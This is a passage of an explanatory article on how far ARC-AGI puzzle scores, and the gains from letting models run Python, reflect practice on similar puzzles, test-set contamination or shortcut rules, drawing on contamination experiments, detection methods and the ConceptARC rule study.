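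The main model was a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. NVIDIA says that long reasoning and tool use would have taken longer than the competition allowed. The team therefore had larger models do the difficult reasoning in advance, while generating the puzzles, so that the small model only had to recognise patterns and adapt them.

The system adapted the model to each new puzzle through *test-time training*, which means briefly training it on the puzzle's example pairs, and so changing its weights, before it answers. NVARC also included an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller network.

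Leaked puzzles can't explain the 24%, because ARC Prize never sends the private set to anyone. Systems built from synthetic practice puzzles and test-time training can therefore solve puzzles their developers have never seen. For comparison, plain GPT-OSS-120B, with about 30 times as many parameters, scored 6% on the public puzzles, and Trelis's 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.67% on the semi-private ones.

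But the score doesn't show how much the synthetic puzzles contributed. The second-placed team, the ARChitects, scored 16.53% with a different kind of model, so the 7.5-point difference doesn't measure their effect. Measuring it would require running NVARC's system again without the 103,000 synthetic puzzles.

Systems can also reach scores in this range without practice. Case and Danger's program search, which has no neural network to train, solved 13.33% of the public puzzles. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the competition's running leaderboard, where NVIDIA reports 27.64% for NVARC alone. If both scores come from the same puzzles, the search solved some that the trained network missed.

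### What the Hierarchical Reasoning Model learned from other puzzles

A more direct measurement comes from an even smaller network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters and scored 41% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Sapient credited the model's brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module works with a fast one that handles details. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports ARC Prize's tests of which parts of the system mattered.

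HRM, which is not a language model, trains on a puzzle's examples beforehand instead of reading them when it answers. Each puzzle has an identifying code, and HRM learns to associate the code with a transformation. At the test it receives only the code and a new input grid, so it can be used only on puzzles whose examples were in its training data. ARC Prize does not consider this leakage, because the examples are part of the question and HRM never trains on the test answers.

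Sapient trained HRM on the examples from 960 puzzles: the 400 evaluation puzzles, the 400 public training puzzles and 160 from a related benchmark, ConceptARC. ARC Prize trained it again on the evaluation puzzles alone.

| System | Puzzles whose examples it trained on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Only the one it is solving | 21% |
| HRM | 400 evaluation puzzles | 31% |
| HRM | 400 evaluation puzzles and 560 others | 41% |

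The 10-point difference between the two versions of HRM is a fairly direct measure of class exposure, because none of the 560 extra puzzles were on the test. ARC Prize calls the difference relatively small and concludes that most of HRM's performance comes from training on the examples of the puzzles it has to solve. But 10 points is a large gain from class exposure to only 560 puzzles.

The full effect may be larger, since HRM could also learn from one evaluation puzzle how to solve another. CompressARC, a 76,000-parameter network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, avoids this by starting from scratch on every puzzle. ARC Prize did not test HRM this way, but guesses that it would score about the same as CompressARC, which would put the benefit of training on other puzzles at around 20 points.

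ARC Prize also tested the effects of HRM's design and its refinement loop separately. The loop feeds the predicted grid back into the network to be improved. Replacing HRM with an ordinary transformer (the standard design behind language models) of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 points. The loop mattered much more, as a single refinement added 13 points and eight passes scored twice as high as one.

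This loop runs no code and has no verifier to compare candidates with the examples. Feeding a network's answer back into it can therefore help without an external check, at least if the network was trained that way.

Most of the benefit came from training. A version trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at the test scored over 15 points higher than a version trained with one pass. Allowing more passes at the test added less. Something similar could happen in language models trained with a code loop. If practice with Python also makes a model better at reasoning in text, its plain score rises, and the loop gain understates the loop's contribution.

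Later results support the finding about HRM's design. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaces HRM's two modules with a single network and has only 7 million parameters. It improves a rough answer in up to 16 steps while keeping a separate internal state. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports almost the same scores, 44% and 7%, for a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half.

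### Why these results say little about large models

The Tiny Recursive Model scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly above the 6% of plain GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 17,000 times as many parameters. In 2026 Faisal reported that a network with 76 million parameters had scored 35.69% on the competition's running leaderboard, more than plain Gemini 3 Pro's 31% on the semi-private set. Evidently a system without language or broad knowledge can get scores that would have looked impressive for a large model a year earlier.

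The small systems practise on similar puzzles, but they also change their weights for the puzzles they are solving, which the large models in the code-loop experiments did not do. The small systems' results therefore don't show that the large models' scores must also come from practice. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes that methods do their computation at different stages, so equal scores need not mean equal transfer to new puzzles. For example, NVARC scored 24% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 26% with Python, but NVARC prepared with synthetic puzzles and retrained on each test puzzle, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote and tested programs with fixed weights.

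HRM's 10 points could overestimate or underestimate the effect on a large model. A model that has already learned about gravity, symmetry and counting from other data may learn little from another 560 grid puzzles. But a company could generate millions of puzzles, and a large model could learn much more from them than HRM can. The amount of ARC-like data used to train the leading models is unknown, so the effect could be anywhere from a few points to most of the score.

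These small systems also don't show how much the gain from a code loop depends on exposure to ARC-like puzzles. Measuring that would require training only one of two copies of the same language model on such puzzles, then testing both with and without Python. Researchers have run experiments of this kind for item leakage by deliberately training models on test problems.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

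Outsiders without access to the training data can look for signs of exposure by changing how a puzzle looks but not its rule. For example, replacing the 3s in a grid with @s makes no difference to a person who understands that objects fall until they hit something, but it might lower the score of a model that has practised on thousands of digit grids.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-5.2 at its medium reasoning setting. They replaced each digit with a fixed symbol, such as ! for 0 and @ for 3, kept the prompt the same, and ran each version twice.

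| Public evaluation puzzles | Digits | Symbols | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% | 14 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% | 8 points |

The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is too large to be chance. The drop on ARC-AGI-2 is less certain, because the set is smaller and the two runs with symbols differ by more than 3 points. Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits by training on ARC puzzles, so its usual scores overstate how well it handles new puzzles. They call the experiment preliminary.

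Other explanations are possible. A row of punctuation may split into tokens that don't line up with the cells. Symbols such as # and & also have meanings in code that could interfere. And training data includes many tables of numbers, so models may handle digits better for reasons unrelated to ARC. Land found that a poor choice of text format lowered performance by around 10% even when the colours stayed the same.

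To help separate these explanations, researchers could make the same substitution in grid problems that look nothing like ARC, such as counting the cells of each kind in a table. If the score fell just as much there, practice on ARC would be a poor explanation for the drop.

A better test of the colour scheme would be to keep the digits but swap them around, so that every 3 becomes a 6, every 6 becomes an 8, and so on. The text would be as easy to read as before, and only the link between digits and ARC's usual colours would change. If GPT-5.2's score fell, that would show the model relies on that link. Nobody seems to have published this test for a large model, although it would be easy to run.

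Passing this test would be only weak evidence that a model had not trained on ARC-like puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how small networks train on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the grids rotated or mirrored and the colours shuffled at random. A network trained this way should do equally well whichever digit stands for which colour, even though it has trained heavily on ARC. Swapping digits can reveal whether a model relies on the usual colour coding, but not whether it has practised the puzzles' rules.

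This also makes the 14-point drop hard to interpret as a measure of exposure. GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when symbols replaced the digits, so it kept most of its original score. It may have solved some of those puzzles by applying rules it had practised with digits, and the drop would not capture that exposure. Part of the drop may also have nothing to do with ARC.

Repeating the experiment with a Python session would be informative, but the result would need careful interpretation. A model with Python can turn the symbols back into digits with one line of code, so its score would probably fall less than the plain model's. The loop gain would then rise, even though Python had only undone the experimenter's change.

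Another approach is to test the same puzzle in more than one way. *PotARCin* (2026) adds five tests for each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. These puzzles have been public since 2019, and companies are free to train on them.

| Model | Correct output grid | Passed all five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
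| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

Lower scores in the last column are to be expected, since a model that passed each of the five tests 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid 24 percentage points more often than Kimi K2.5, but passed all five of the other tests no more often. A higher score on output grids, which are all that ARC counts, can therefore overstate how much better one model understands the puzzles than another. Practice with output grids could cause this, but so could a weakness in one or two of the other tests. Opus scored lowest on definition and classification.

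### Is practice a flaw or the point of training?

One reply is that training is meant to teach a domain from examples. ARC Prize publishes its training puzzles so that systems can learn the format and the core knowledge behind it. A student who practises on old exams isn't cheating, as long as the real exam has new questions. The private set's puzzles were new to NVARC, and it solved a quarter of them.

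ARC Prize partly agrees. It regards the rise in scores as real progress because reasoning models can adapt to puzzles some distance from their training data. The same public puzzles were available to earlier models but did little to raise their scores. GPT-4o scored only 5% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, more than four years after the public puzzles came out.

But ARC's designers wanted to measure how well a system copes with puzzles it could not prepare for. ARC-AGI-2's human testers had no special training and needed about five minutes per puzzle. At that pace, a person would need more than four years of full-time work to get through NVARC's 103,000 synthetic puzzles. A person and a model may therefore reach the same score in very different ways, and the person's score is better evidence of an ability to handle something unfamiliar.

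A company that needs software to solve grid puzzles can ignore where the skill came from, but the source matters a great deal for the claim by Chakravorty and colleagues that Python reveals fluid intelligence. Practice on similar puzzles may have supplied many of the ideas that GPT-OSS-120B tested in Python. If so, its 20-point gain partly reflects knowledge that the model could not apply reliably without Python.

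ARC Prize responded by replacing the grid puzzles with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It has since measured GPT-6 Astra's score on these games at 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

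## Models trained on test problems on purpose

Gemini 3's colour names showed that its training data included ARC material, but not how much this added to its score. Researchers can measure the effect of leaked problems by training models and choosing which test problems to include in the training data. The experiments below use mathematics, general knowledge and logic tests, not ARC puzzles, and none involves a code loop, but they show how many copies of a problem a model needs to recall it, when that recall fails and what carries over to new problems.

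### Copies of a mathematics test in the training text

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, and their training text included between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text. Most earlier experiments had used multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to pick the right option.

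Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test problems scored close to models trained on none, which solved almost nothing. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly 100%. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

The models had memorised the test without learning the mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, no score exceeded 0.04%. But models this small can't do competition mathematics, so a more capable model might learn more from leaked solutions.

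A single copy did lower the models' *loss*, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Almost every model trained on one copy had a lower loss on the test than the fitted curve predicts for a model trained without the test, even with unlimited computing power. A leak can therefore be measurable even when it is much too small to affect the score.

Recall was less reliable when solutions were long or sampling was random. *Temperature* sets how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. With 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. With 1,000 copies, the overall score fell by a factor of 40, to the level of the clean models.

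Schaeffer and colleagues explain this with a formula. If the average loss at the *t*-th token is *E* + *A* · *t*⁻ᵅ, the chance of reproducing a solution of *T* tokens is roughly

*P*(*T*) ≈ exp[ −*E*(*T* − 1) − *A*(*T*¹⁻ᵅ − 1) / (1 − *α*) ].

*E* is the uncertainty that remains however far the model gets, and *α* is how fast the rest shrinks as it proceeds. If *E* = 0, *A* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.5, the model reproduces 100 tokens 17% of the time and 400 tokens 2% of the time. If *α* is 2 instead, it reproduces either length about 90% of the time, because it rarely makes a mistake once it has started correctly. A higher temperature lowers the effective *α*.

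Further training mostly weakened the models' memory of the test. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new, which raised the loss on the test for heavily contaminated models. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems helped models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and hurt those trained on more. A drop in score after fine-tuning can therefore mean that a model is forgetting leaked answers.

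### Larger models in clean and contaminated pairs

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair trained on the same 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, but one also trained on test items from several benchmarks. Each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, so differences between these groups of items can't come from one group having easier items.

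A single copy of the test items raised the accuracy of models trained on 100 billion tokens on three of the benchmarks, which need only a short or multiple-choice answer. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones, and models trained on more text needed more copies. Models that saw the items only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, and memorization was strongest when the items appeared in the last quarter.

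Neither Schaeffer's threshold of 100 copies nor Hubble's single copy applies directly to GPT-OSS-120B, which is far larger than any of these models. ARC puzzles added late in training, when a company teaches a model to reason, would probably have more effect than the same puzzles in early web text.

The Hubble models gained little on test items they had not seen. They improved slightly on one benchmark and in some settings of another, but got worse on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun or blank refers to. Their performance on items they had seen also depended on the format. After seeing WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions, the 8-billion-parameter models did worse at filling in the blanks in those items than in items they had never seen.

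### When leaked problems help with new ones

Fine-tuning a capable model on worked solutions gives a different result. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write out the reasoning for half the items in a benchmark. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these worked solutions, then tested it on both halves of the benchmark.

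| Benchmark | Type of problem | Gain on the half it trained on | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Deduction from stories | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grids | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 17 | 9 |

More than half of the ZebraLogic gain carried over to puzzles the model had not trained on, so comparing scores on public and unpublished puzzles would miss much of the effect of a leak like this. The plain score would rise by 11.5 points on the public half and 6.5 on the unpublished half, a difference of only 5 points.

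Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR items barely changed the MuSR score, which suggests that the type of problem mattered, although some of the improvement could have come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning in general. Spiesberger and colleagues also found little transfer to related benchmarks, but Olmo 3 scored near chance on the one they compared with MuSR.

In a further experiment, only 4 in every 10,000 training items were equivalent to a MuSR problem, a rate based on real training data. Scores on the MuSR items held out from training still rose by 10 to 11 points, so class exposure at a known rate had a large effect. This experiment comes closest to measuring what practice on ARC-like problems might do to a language model, but MuSR isn't ARC, and nobody measured whether code would have raised scores by more or less after this training.

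Developers also train models on test problems by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, although the model's developers had tried to filter out benchmark problems. The developers have since fixed the error. None of the standard filters removed more than 6.5% of equivalent problems that were worded differently.

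### Correcting a score by planting test items

Most work on leakage tries to detect it. In May 2026, Wei, Li and colleagues proposed a way to estimate what a model would have scored without leakage, in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. The developer deliberately adds a few test items to the training data a known number of times. Because the developer knows which items the model saw, they can learn how its loss differs between seen and unseen items.

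The full method makes two estimates for each item *i*: the probability *c*ᵢ that it leaked, and the probability *q*ᵢ that the model would have solved it anyway. The second comes from how well another language model does on the item. If *y*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score for *n* items is

(1/*n*) · Σ [ *c*ᵢ · *q*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ) · *y*ᵢ ].

The formula mostly keeps the observed result for items that look clean, and mostly replaces it with the estimate for items that look leaked.

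Suppose a model solves 7 of 10 puzzles.

| Puzzles | Solved | Chance of a leak, *c* | Chance of solving it anyway, *q* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 suspicious ones | 4 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 4 × (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.3 |
| 3 others | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) = 2.85 |
| 3 others | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.15 |

The contributions add up to 4.3, so the corrected score is 43% instead of 70%. A simpler method weights each puzzle by 1 − *c*, which almost removes the suspicious ones, and gives a score of 3.1/5.8, or 53%. This score is too high if the suspicious puzzles are harder than the rest.

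Wei and colleagues tested the correction on the Hubble pairs, where the clean model shows the true score. In each simulated test, 30% of 500 items had leaked. These are the typical errors, in percentage points, on the general-knowledge test MMLU:

| Method | Random items, 1 copy | Random items, 64 or 256 copies | Hard items, 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 13.1 | 29.2 |
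| Reduce the weight of suspicious items | 1.7 | 6.4 | 22.3 |
| Full correction | 2.3 | 1.8 | 15.4 |

The full correction works very well when a heavy leak affects random items, but leaves a large error when the leak affects the hard ones. Ten planted items are enough to calibrate the estimate of *c*, but estimating *q* takes several hundred clean items.

Correcting the gain from a code-running loop would require correcting the scores with and without the loop separately. The chance of a leak is the same for both, but the chance of solving a puzzle without having been trained on it is higher with Python. The method also requires the developer to plant the items before training, and it has so far been tried only on exact copies, so it can't show what GPT-OSS-120B or MiniMax M2.1 were trained on.

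### Qwen's gains from random rewards

In 2025 several groups reported that reinforcement learning raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. One explanation was that the models already had strong mathematical ability and almost any training would bring it out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had memorised the test.

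They used a *prefix-completion test*, which gives the model the first part of a problem and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. The table shows how often each model did this when given the first 60% of a problem. MATH-500 is a selection of problems from the MATH test, and AIME is a yearly American math competition.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
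|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets came out after Qwen2.5. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, but only 2% of the LiveMathBench ones. Some of its answers included Python code that nobody had asked it to run, which suggests that worked solutions had leaked along with the problems.

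A later check supports the main result. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran the test on seven open models with competition problems too recent for most of them to have seen. The models never completed a problem exactly when they saw 40% or 60% of it. When they saw 80%, they completed 8.6% of them exactly, because often only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" was left.

To find out whether the leak explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, and its score passed what the original model achieved with the best of 16 answers. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse.

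They also explain how random rewards could help a model recall answers. The training method limits how much a token's probability can rise in one update, for example to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 50% can then rise only to 60%, but the limit for a token at 85% is 102%, so it has no effect. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen tokens that already have a high probability, including those in memorised answers.

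The evidence that MATH-500 leaked is strong, but it is less clear that the leak caused the gains, because long sums with decimals differ from competition problems in more than being new. Wu and colleagues also measured the starting scores with a chat format that the base model wasn't used to, and much of the apparent gain only brought it back to its score without that format. In a code-loop experiment, the score without the loop can be too low for a similar reason, which makes the gain from the loop look larger.

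### Memorised grids, programs and rules

Memorising a puzzle's answer grid raises a model's score more without Python than with it, and the reverse is true of memorising a program. Memorising a *rule*, such as "fill the grid with the most common colour", helps in both cases, and its effect on the gain from running code depends on how reliably the model can apply the rule without Python. Suppose a model solves 10% of puzzles without Python and 40% with it, and can write a working program 95% of the time once it knows the rule.

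| What the model remembers | Plain | Loop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| The rule, which it applies correctly in text half the time | 50% | 95% | 45 |
| The rule, which it applies correctly in text 90% of the time | 90% | 95% | 5 |

So leaked rules can make a code-running loop look more useful for a model that makes many slips in text, and less useful for one that makes few.

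The findings on solution length suggest that programs are also easier to recall than large grids. A model that recalls each token correctly 99.9% of the time would reproduce a 100-token program without error 90% of the time, but a 900-cell grid, at one token per cell, only 41% of the time. Real grids are often smaller and more repetitive, so the difference will usually be less.

A verifier could also make weakly memorized solutions useful. If a model rarely recalls a program correctly, a loop can still find the correct version by sampling many programs and running them on the examples, while a model that outputs grids directly has no such way to check them. High temperature removed the benefit of leakage in Schaeffer's experiment, but it might not in a loop that samples many programs.

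Hubble's results on format suggest that a model that memorised a puzzle in one format may not recall it in another. A code loop may present a puzzle as variables in a Python session, while the plain model reads it as text, so a leaked grid could help in only one condition.

Word-for-word recall probably doesn't explain most of the leading models' ARC scores, though practice with the puzzles' rules still might. The small models that had memorised MATH scored almost zero once the numbers or wording changed. GPT-5.2 kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols. It could have translated the symbols back into digits in its reasoning, but a model that only reproduced memorised grids would have done much worse.

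### Tests that need the weights

Outsiders can run some leakage tests only if they have the model's weights, and others need the training data.

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing public and unpublished scores | Scores on both sets |
| Prefix completion | A model that continues raw text, in practice usually open weights |
| Loss and related measures | Probabilities for each token, usually from open weights |
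| Reading the model's internal activations | Open weights |
| Searching for the test problems | The training data |
| Planting test items | Control over training |

Prefix completion, which tests for contamination by asking a model to continue a test question, works poorly on chat models. In the contamination check for *KMMMU*, a benchmark of Korean exam questions, three leading models mostly refused to continue the questions or continued them badly (*KMMMU*, 2026). That could mean the models hadn't seen the questions, or only that their training discouraged this kind of answer.

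Measures based on loss find heavy leaks but not light ones. In the Hubble models, the best of these measures ranked an MMLU item that appeared 16 times in the training data above an unseen item 94% of the time. For an item that appeared once, the figure was 58%, and guessing would give 50%. Another approach samples many answers and checks whether they are suspiciously alike. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) found that this approach did no better than chance on small models known to have trained on the test, while loss-based measures did detect the training.

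Methods that look inside a model are meant to catch leaks that these tests miss. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tracks how strongly a model favours each digit at each layer. The theory is that a model settles on a memorised answer at an earlier layer than one it has to work out. For reworded problems, the detector flagged 63% of the suspected leaks in Qwen2.5-7B, while prefix completion flagged 17%. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on chosen problems until it could complete 78.5% of them exactly, the detector flagged only 45%.

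Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, is more sceptical, because a classifier trained on a model's activations can tell old problems from new ones by their topic or style, even if the model has seen neither. After correcting for these differences, Braun found no reliable sign of leakage, even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The method needs a second set of problems that readers could not tell from the first. ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles come close, but only ARC Prize could use them.

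Nobody seems to have published any of these tests on ARC puzzles for GPT-OSS-120B or MiniMax M2.1, although anyone can download the weights of both. Finding no leakage would be only weak evidence that there was none, because both models went through a lot of reinforcement learning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that such training can hide earlier leakage from detectors.

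A positive result would be more informative, provided the test suited the puzzles. The tester could show the model the first two example pairs, as they appear in the public file, and ask for the third *input* grid. The rule doesn't determine that grid, so an exact copy of a complicated one would be hard to explain without leakage. Asking the model to complete an answer grid would not work, because a model that understands the rule can do that without having seen the puzzle. For solution programs, the tester could supply the first few lines of a published program and check whether the model continues it word for word.

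Even if researchers found a leak, they would not know how much of the gain from the code-running loop it caused. To measure this, they could fine-tune three copies of GPT-OSS-120B on the same puzzles, one with answer grids, one with programs and one with rules in words. They could then compare each copy's scores with the original model's, with and without Python.

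## ConceptARC: right answers reached by the wrong rule

A model can also score well on puzzles it has never seen by using a rule that the designer did not intend. The answer grid doesn't show which rule the model used, so Beger and colleagues, who also ran the symbol test on GPT-5.2, asked models to state their rules. They tested the models with and without Python, and showed the puzzles as text or as images.

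The puzzles come from ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). It covers 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test inputs each, which makes 160 puzzles and 480 test inputs. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people, and each focuses on one concept, so the intended rule is usually clear.

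The main models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. The prompt either banned Python or allowed it if needed. o3 ran at low and medium reasoning effort, and the other two at roughly medium. Each model answered once per test input, giving a rule in words and a grid. Beger and colleagues compared these answers with those from the 2023 study, in which people saw the puzzles as images.

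Unlike in the Python sessions of Chakravorty and colleagues, the models here submitted a grid instead of a program and did not have to test their rule on the examples.

The researchers then sorted the rules into three groups. An *intended* rule captures the designer's concept. An *unintended* rule works on all the examples but misses the concept. A *wrong* rule fails on the examples. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of judges agreed 85% of the time.

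### Finding the middle colour without looking at the middle

In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude, with Python available, stated a different rule: find the colours that appear least often, sort them by colour number, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits the examples and gave the correct test answer.

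Some invented rows show how that can happen.

| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 2 5 2 2 (example) | 5 | 5 |
| 1 4 7 (example) | 4 | 4 |
| 3 6 8 (test) | 6 | 6 |
| 7 1 4 (new row) | 1 | 4 |

The digits in the second and third rows happen to increase from left to right, so the second smallest is also the middle one. The last row breaks that pattern, and only the intended rule still works. A verifier with only the two examples would accept both rules.

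Other shortcuts fail on the test. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule also fits every example, but Gemini's answer was wrong.

### Python helped with images, but rarely with text

| Model | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
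| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 70.8% | 77.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People scored 73%. When the puzzles were given as text, only o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored higher with Python than without it. In these scores, a correct grid in the wrong format counts as a failure. If such grids count as correct, o4-mini's gain with Python shrinks from 7 points to 5, and Claude's loss grows from 5 points to 13.

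When the puzzles were shown as images, Python raised o3's score by 24 points at medium effort. Models often misjudged the size of the grid in an image, and with Python they could use image-processing software to read the grid. Claude and Gemini gained less than 2 points, so access to the software was not enough to produce a large gain.

Without Python, o3 at medium effort stated the intended rule for about 30% of the image inputs but produced the correct grid for only 6%. With Python, these figures rose to 40% and 29%. The share of correct grids rose much more than the share of intended rules, so Python mainly helped o3 turn the rules it found into correct grids. Better perception may also explain some of the additional intended rules, since it is hard to find a rule in a misread grid.

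This supports the view that code helped these models with perception more than with abstraction. But Python also raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on ARC-AGI-2 by 20 points, and those puzzles were presented as text, so help with perception can't explain all the gains from code loops.

The results may differ partly because Python had fewer errors to fix on ConceptARC. At medium effort without Python, o3 stated the intended rule for only 8% of the text puzzles it got wrong. Applying those rules correctly would have added about 2 points to its score. ConceptARC's rules are also simple, so testing several ideas in code may help less. And since Python was optional, the models may often not have used it to check their rules.

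### How often correct grids came with other rules

The next table covers only correct grids. The models had text, Python and medium effort, while people had images.

| | Intended | Unintended | Wrong | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

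About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% for people. The true difference could be smaller, because nearly a fifth of the people's rules were unclear or missing. If all of those were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the figure for people would be 26%.

People also could not have sorted colours by number, as Claude did, because they never saw the numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might use some of the same shortcuts. They argue that this doesn't affect their main point, which is that others have treated high scores on the text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

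Among o3's correct text grids, Python had no consistent effect on the share with unintended or wrong rules. At low effort the share rose from 27.7% to 32.5%, and at medium effort it fell from 31.6% to 27.2%. Either change could be due to chance. With images, o3 produced so few correct grids without Python that a comparison would mean little.

Combining the figures for correct and incorrect grids gives the share of each kind of rule across all 480 test inputs.

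| o3 | Intended | Unintended | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, low effort | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Text, low effort, with Python | 48% | 28% | 21% |
| Text, medium effort | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| Text, medium effort, with Python | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Images, medium effort | 30% | 6% | 56% |
| Images, medium effort, with Python | 40% | 19% | 36% |

In all three comparisons, Python reduced the share of wrong rules, as we would expect if o3 sometimes used it to test a rule on the examples. It did not reduce the share of unintended rules, which pass such a test. With images, the unintended share tripled, perhaps because converting an image to digits exposes number patterns. The changes with text are small, and some may be due to chance.

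A higher score can therefore partly reflect shortcuts, even if nothing has leaked. Without Python, raising o3's effort from low to medium added 9 points to its text score, but only about 3 of those points came from correct grids with intended rules. With Python, the same increase in effort added 8 points, all from correct grids with intended rules. The score alone thus reveals little about the rules behind it, though part of the difference between the two results may be luck, since each setting was run only once.

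### What a verifier would let through

o3's incorrect answers show how much a verifier could have helped. At medium effort with Python, o3 got 117 text inputs wrong.

| Stated rule | Wrong answers | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 11 | Running the rule as code |
| Wrong | 42 | Testing the rule on the examples |
| Unintended | 61 | More examples, or a stricter test |
| Unclear | 3 | |

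More than half of the wrong answers came with a rule that fits every example. A code loop with a perfect interpreter and verifier would still have accepted those rules.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, found a much lower share on ARC-AGI-1. They started from a correct program for each puzzle and had a language model change a few lines, keeping any version that reproduced a wrong answer from a person or model. They found such a program for about half of the wrong answers. Among those, the program fit every example for only 1.7% of people's answers and 6.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's. For another 40% of Qwen's answers, the program fit some of the examples but not all, so a verifier would have caught the error.

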